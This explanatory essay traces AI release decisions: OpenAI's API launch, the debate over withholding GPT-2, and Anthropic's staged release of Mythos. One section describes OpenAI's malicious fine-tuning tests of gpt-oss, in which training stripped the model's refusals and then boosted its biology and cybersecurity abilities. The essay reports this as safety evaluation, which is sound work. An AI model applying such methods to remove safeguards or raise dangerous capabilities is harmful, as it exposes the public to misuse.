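OpenAI launched the API on 11 June 2020 as a private trial, and the first users included Reddit and Quizlet. The company gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release (OpenAI, 2020). Sales would help pay for research, including work on safety and policy. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by withdrawing access, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model.

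Under its rules, OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live, checking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It worried most about programs that let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject. A developer could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, filtering it or limiting its length. OpenAI cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

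The safety argument was sound but limited. With GPT-2, OpenAI had searched public forums for signs of misuse, whereas the API gave it direct experience of what customers did. *Language model safety and misuse*, written about two years after the launch, reported that misuse often took different forms from those OpenAI had feared most. But the safety argument also favoured the option that made money, and OpenAI listed the money first among its reasons. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). By then the API had attracted tens of thousands of applications.

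The API only partly matches the plan Hao attributes to Amodei. OpenAI kept the weights private, but it published the model's design and training recipe in May and began selling access within weeks. Amodei did not sign the launch announcement, which Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed.

### The split

The story that Amodei left OpenAI in revolt against the API is a rumour. Big Technology's profile, which draws on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei, his friends, colleagues and competitors, describes bitter infighting but doesn't mention a dispute over the API itself. It reports that Amodei controlled how models were built, but not when OpenAI released them, how it deployed them, whom it hired or how it presented itself to the public. He and a close group of colleagues had very different ideas from the leadership about all of these. Jack Clark, a member of the group, recalls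 spending half their time trying to convince other people and half working.

Some colleagues at OpenAI found Amodei heavy-handed and too keen on secrecy, and some thought his focus on safety was a way to take control of the company. He probably did not object to selling access in principle, since by 2025 Anthropic earned most of its revenue through its own API.

Amodei told his colleagues in December 2020 that he was leaving. OpenAI published a friendly statement in which he thanked Altman, said he was proud of their work together and said they shared the goal of safe AGI. OpenAI said his new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Clark, Daniela Amodei and a handful of others left with him to found Anthropic. Its founders also included Kaplan, McCandlish, and Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, so OpenAI lost much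 of the group behind its scaling work.

His own explanation was much sharper by 2025, when he told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere, however well the technical work is going. Anyone who works for a leader who is not, he said, is "just contributing to something bad". This is one side's account of a bitter split, given when Anthropic and OpenAI were direct competitors. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's decisions on partnerships and model releases had since become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic.

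### Did he speed up a race?

Some people who worry about AI safety hold Amodei partly responsible for the race he was trying to get ahead of. GPT-3 showed that scaling worked, the two papers explained how to do it, and the API suggested that customers would pay. A lead is useful only until others catch up, and publishing the methods made it easier for them to do so.

The usual reply is that somebody else would have done it soon, and the GPT-3 paper contains evidence for that. Other companies had already built models larger than GPT-2, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 had used roughly a tenth of GPT-3's computing power. Google had also invented the Transformer and had the means to build a model like GPT-3.

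Google lacked the will to spend so much on one model. Hao reports that after GPT-3 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power for a single giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Meta refused its researchers' requests for similar resources. Chinese companies took an interest but did not drop their other projects. Hao concludes that nobody, even in Silicon Valley, put "unqualified sums" into scaling until after ChatGPT. A commenter in *Are we in an AI overhang*, a forum discussion that followed GPT-3, had similarly argued that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in scaling the way Sutskever and Amodei did.

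This evidence weakens both the claim that rivals were about to build their own GPT-3 and the charge against Amodei. If most rivals waited for ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched almost two years after he left, then GPT-3 alone did not start the spending race. But Hao writes that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and ChatGPT grew out of the GPT-3 line. Probably, others would have scaled up eventually and Amodei brought the date forward, though nobody can say by how much. OpenAI did get a lead, but Amodei was gone within months and had no say in how the company used it.

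Amodei's public position on speed has since changed. In 2019 he had hoped to gain time by developing the technology before others did. In 2025 he told Big Technology that he warned about risks "so that we don't have to slow down". On 12 September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). "We must make wise use of the time we gain", Amodei wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* (2026).

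## Was OpenAI right to hold GPT-2 back?

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, the first time Amodei put his name to withholding a model, many of his fellow machine-learning researchers objected. They saw the decision as a deliberate attempt to create hype and thought it damaged academic openness. People in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They appreciated the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

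### Had OpenAI shown that GPT-2 was dangerous?

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 included sample texts and a list of misuses that its staff could imagine, but no experiment showing that anyone could carry them out. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang (2019) criticized the best-known sample, a news story about unicorns that speak English. The unicorns seem to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang thought that a nonsensical prompt made nonsense in the answer harder to notice, and that nobody could directly misuse text of the quality OpenAI had published.

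Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered him in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (Zelikman, 2019). He argued that fake news had never needed to be consistent and only had to repeat roughly what the headline said. He worried more about short comments. Fake posts in favour of ending US net neutrality rules had been easy to spot because they nearly all followed the same format, and GPT-2 could have written each one differently. The later surveys of readers partly support him, since many people noticed GPT-2's mistakes but explained them away.

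Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, also doubted the danger. She worried that the field was closing up "just because we suddenly feel there is a threat", as VentureBeat reported. But she mainly argued that withholding the model would not help even if the threat was real.

Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, replied that the company was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. That is a weak reason on its own, because the makers of almost any new general-purpose tool could say the same. The better argument is that OpenAI could publish the weights later but could never take them back. If waiting does little harm and a mistake is permanent, it makes sense to wait without proof. But this justifies only a delay long enough to collect evidence, and OpenAI started with very little. In *Import AI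 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) concedes that OpenAI had run no experiment to back up its warning that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others.

### Did it hurt researchers and defenders?

Anandkumar thought the policy would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious users, who could work from the published paper. The EFF, a digital-rights group, also objected that the policy stopped independent researchers from studying the risks OpenAI had raised.

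Zhang went further and argued that openness was itself the defence. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Society can protect itself from destructive technologies only by restricting access, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. In Zhang's view, Photoshop has done little harm because everybody now knows this.

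Zelikman didn't think the comparison worked for text, because people have always told each other things mainly in words, with pictures as support. If anyone could fill a forum with convincing fake comments, he expected websites to start verifying every user's identity, or people to talk only to those they already trusted. Zhang's argument has another problem. Readers can know that fakes exist without knowing which comments are fake, and they may start to doubt real ones.

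Vanya Cohen, who had helped build the public copy OpenGPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. This was only partly true. To build a detector, researchers mainly needed samples of GPT-2's writing, and in May OpenAI published about 250,000 of them for each model size and sampling method. OpenAI's own best detector was based on a different model, RoBERTa. But outsiders could not fine-tune the full GPT-2 and test their detectors on the results, and fine-tuning was one of the things that made its text harder to detect.

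According to OpenAI's timeline, the GROVER team got around this by building its own model and studying detection. Most university groups, unlike a well-funded laboratory, could not do that. Zelikman had proposed sharing GPT-2 with non-profit institutions under contract, and OpenAI did roughly that, but with only four of them.

The two Gradient essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. Zelikman would have supported a delay of some months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time. OpenAI released everything within nine months, but in February it had given no date.

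### Was it a publicity stunt?

VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, was among those who called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Soumith Chintala, who created the PyTorch library, was milder. In a post quoted in KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019), he complained that OpenAI's press campaign had blurred two messages, one about starting a conversation on powerful language models and the other about "our super-powerful world-overtaking model".

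The critics had some grounds to suspect that OpenAI was seeking publicity. It let selected news outlets try a demo of a model that most researchers could not examine, and its February post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But a marketing motive seems less likely given that the same post described the model's failures, OpenAI said publicly that it was unsure of its decision, and GPT-2 was not for sale.

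Some supporters thought the attention itself was useful. Zelikman argued that refusing to release the model at all would put more pressure on lawmakers than delaying it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had helped develop the techniques behind such models and had warned for some time that people might misuse them. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the wider community took notice only when OpenAI showed what could be done.

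OpenAI may have wanted both publicity and caution, but its motive matters less than the effects. One bad effect was that the press coverage seems to have drawn the interest of would-be abusers.

### How much time did the delay buy?

Howard estimated that training a copy of GPT-2 would cost about $50,000. The first GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, so he assumed it would need ten times the computing, or 80 processors for a month. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, and the job would take ten servers. Mistakes might double the total. Alternatively, someone could buy eight processors for about $20,000 and train the model over ten months.

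He concluded that the world had at least a couple of months to prepare. He approved of that, and compared it with computer security, where people who find a flaw are expected to warn those affected before publishing the details. But he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government trying to swing an election, and $100,000 is a small sum for a government. The policy therefore kept GPT-2 mainly from people who could not afford to copy it, including most of those who might have built defences. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. Releasing it would bring misuse sooner, but withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

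Clark now suspects that the delay encouraged copying, because people saw OpenAI break with the field's norms and wanted to prove it wrong. He thinks an ordinary release would have led to fewer replications. That explanation fits OpenGPT-2 but not GROVER, whose makers held back their own larger models. Either way, nobody could have kept such models rare for long, because by Clark's rough estimate the cost of training one fell from $50,000 to $250 in five years.

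Holding GPT-2 back could gain OpenAI months at most. It used the time to study how readers responded to the model's text, how well detectors could identify it, and how the model could be used to produce extremist text, which was a worthwhile use of a short delay. The case that the delay prevented much harm is weaker, because the most capable abusers could have built their own model and the others showed little sign of trying to misuse GPT-2.

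### Was it useful practice?

Zelikman's last argument was that the field should work out its rules on cases with lower stakes before it faced harder ones. He called GPT-2 "a good toy example", so his argument does not depend on the model being very dangerous. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits that included OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been a useful experiment. He said it had shown how many subtle things a developer needs to get right in deciding when and how to publish.

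If a company practices by treating a fairly harmless model as a possible threat, though, people may take its next warning less seriously. Clark's own lessons from the episode are mostly about this risk. He now thinks that strong claims need strong evidence, that anyone who departs from a norm because of an imagined future should expect a backlash, and that he and his colleagues were too quick to assume other people would do what a laboratory like theirs could do.

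### Was the fear wrong, or early?

All four misuses on OpenAI's 2019 list have happened, according to Clark, but mostly with much better models released far later. As of June 2024, he also thought they had mattered less than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been low-grade writing produced to make money online, which was not on the list.

His explanation for the timing is plausible. OpenAI had imagined what a malicious organisation with its own skills might do with GPT-2, but few organisations had those skills. Misuse spread when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use.

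Later reports also indicate that people misuse language models, but they give less evidence of how much harm this does. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of people using the models to write phishing messages, one of the dangers OpenAI named in 2019. Clark's view of the overall damage is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, and models have improved enormously since he gave it.

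OpenAI therefore overestimated the danger of GPT-2. It correctly identified several kinds of misuse, but they only became practical with later models.

### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2's history

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. It said that people who expect a jump treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and gave GPT-2 as the example. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing each system, learning from how people use it, and improving the next one.

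Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left the company, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He wrote that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden jumps, and that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on people's concerns.

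"Ex post, it prob. would have been OK" to release the model at once, he wrote, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. But he argued that this did not make it responsible to do so given what OpenAI knew at the time.

Brundage is right about OpenAI's reasons for holding GPT-2 back. The February 2019 post is about spam, impersonation and fake news, and never mentions AGI. But he overstates the consistency, because OpenAI didn't announce a plan for a staged release until May.

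Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, also defends the decision, saying it looks silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew what the full model would do, and although the answer turned out to be "nothing", he thinks the point of releasing in steps is to find out while it is still possible to turn the model off. But OpenAI could not switch off a version of GPT-2 that people had already downloaded. It could only stop before releasing the next size.

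Mowshowitz's essay also contains what seems to be an earlier wording of OpenAI's post, in which the caution was "disproportionate" rather than "outsized". Brundage also put "disproportionate" in quotation marks when he asked for evidence. OpenAI appears to have softened the sentence but kept GPT-2 as the example.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI again published language model weights, this time for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had a much better way of looking for danger than in 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as harmful as they could.

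Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. The model soon refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities, so a capable attacker could remove its safety training.

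They then tried to make it better at two dangerous subjects. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, and saved the professional-level contests for the final test.

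OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a model whose weights it kept private. It had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, and worse in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

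OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what was already public. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss.

This was an improvement on a list of imagined misuses, although OpenAI still did most of the testing and made the final judgment itself. The comparison with rivals is also flawed, because if every developer publishes models only slightly more dangerous than the best public one, the danger can grow without any single release looking unreasonable.

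The tests also left out the danger that had led OpenAI to hold GPT-2 back. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the company said it would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, for example in propaganda campaigns.

### Claude Mythos

Amodei faced a similar decision in 2026 as head of Anthropic. He wrote in October that the company first had its Mythos-class models in February but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them. It made such models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and listed the delay among nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer.

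| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Feared danger | Fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | Cyberattacks |
| What the company withheld | The weights of the larger versions | Use of the model, except by selected partners |
| Time until general release | Nearly nine months | About four months |
| Can the company undo the release? | No | It can cut off users, but not undo an attack |
| When a rival came close | August 2019, six months after the announcement | By October 2026, about eight months after Anthropic had the model |

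The evidence of danger is easier to check for Mythos than it was for GPT-2. An exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, either works or fails, while the harm from a fake article depends on who reads it and what they believe. Early access to Mythos is also more obviously useful, because defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Early access to GPT-2 in 2019 offered no similar way to protect readers from fake news.

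Rivals limited the value of both delays. In October 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Amodei says Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" for safety. If so, the defenders' head start was valuable but short. Because he is defending his own company, his account is better evidence of what Anthropic did than of how much harm it prevented.

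The 2019 warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI published the full model without any safeguards, and the misuse that followed came mostly from better systems. But Amodei and his co-signatories were not crying wolf, because they thought the danger was possible and said they were unsure, whereas the boy in the fable knows there is no wolf.

The warning about Mythos has not had such a clean test. Anthropic released the model only after giving defenders a head start and adding safeguards, so a lack of disasters since June would not show whether the warning was right. Anthropic should not get credit for every attack that doesn't happen. Outside tests of what the model can do without its safeguards would be much better evidence. The mistake about GPT-2 is a good reason to ask for those tests, but it is weak evidence about whether a far stronger model can break into computers.
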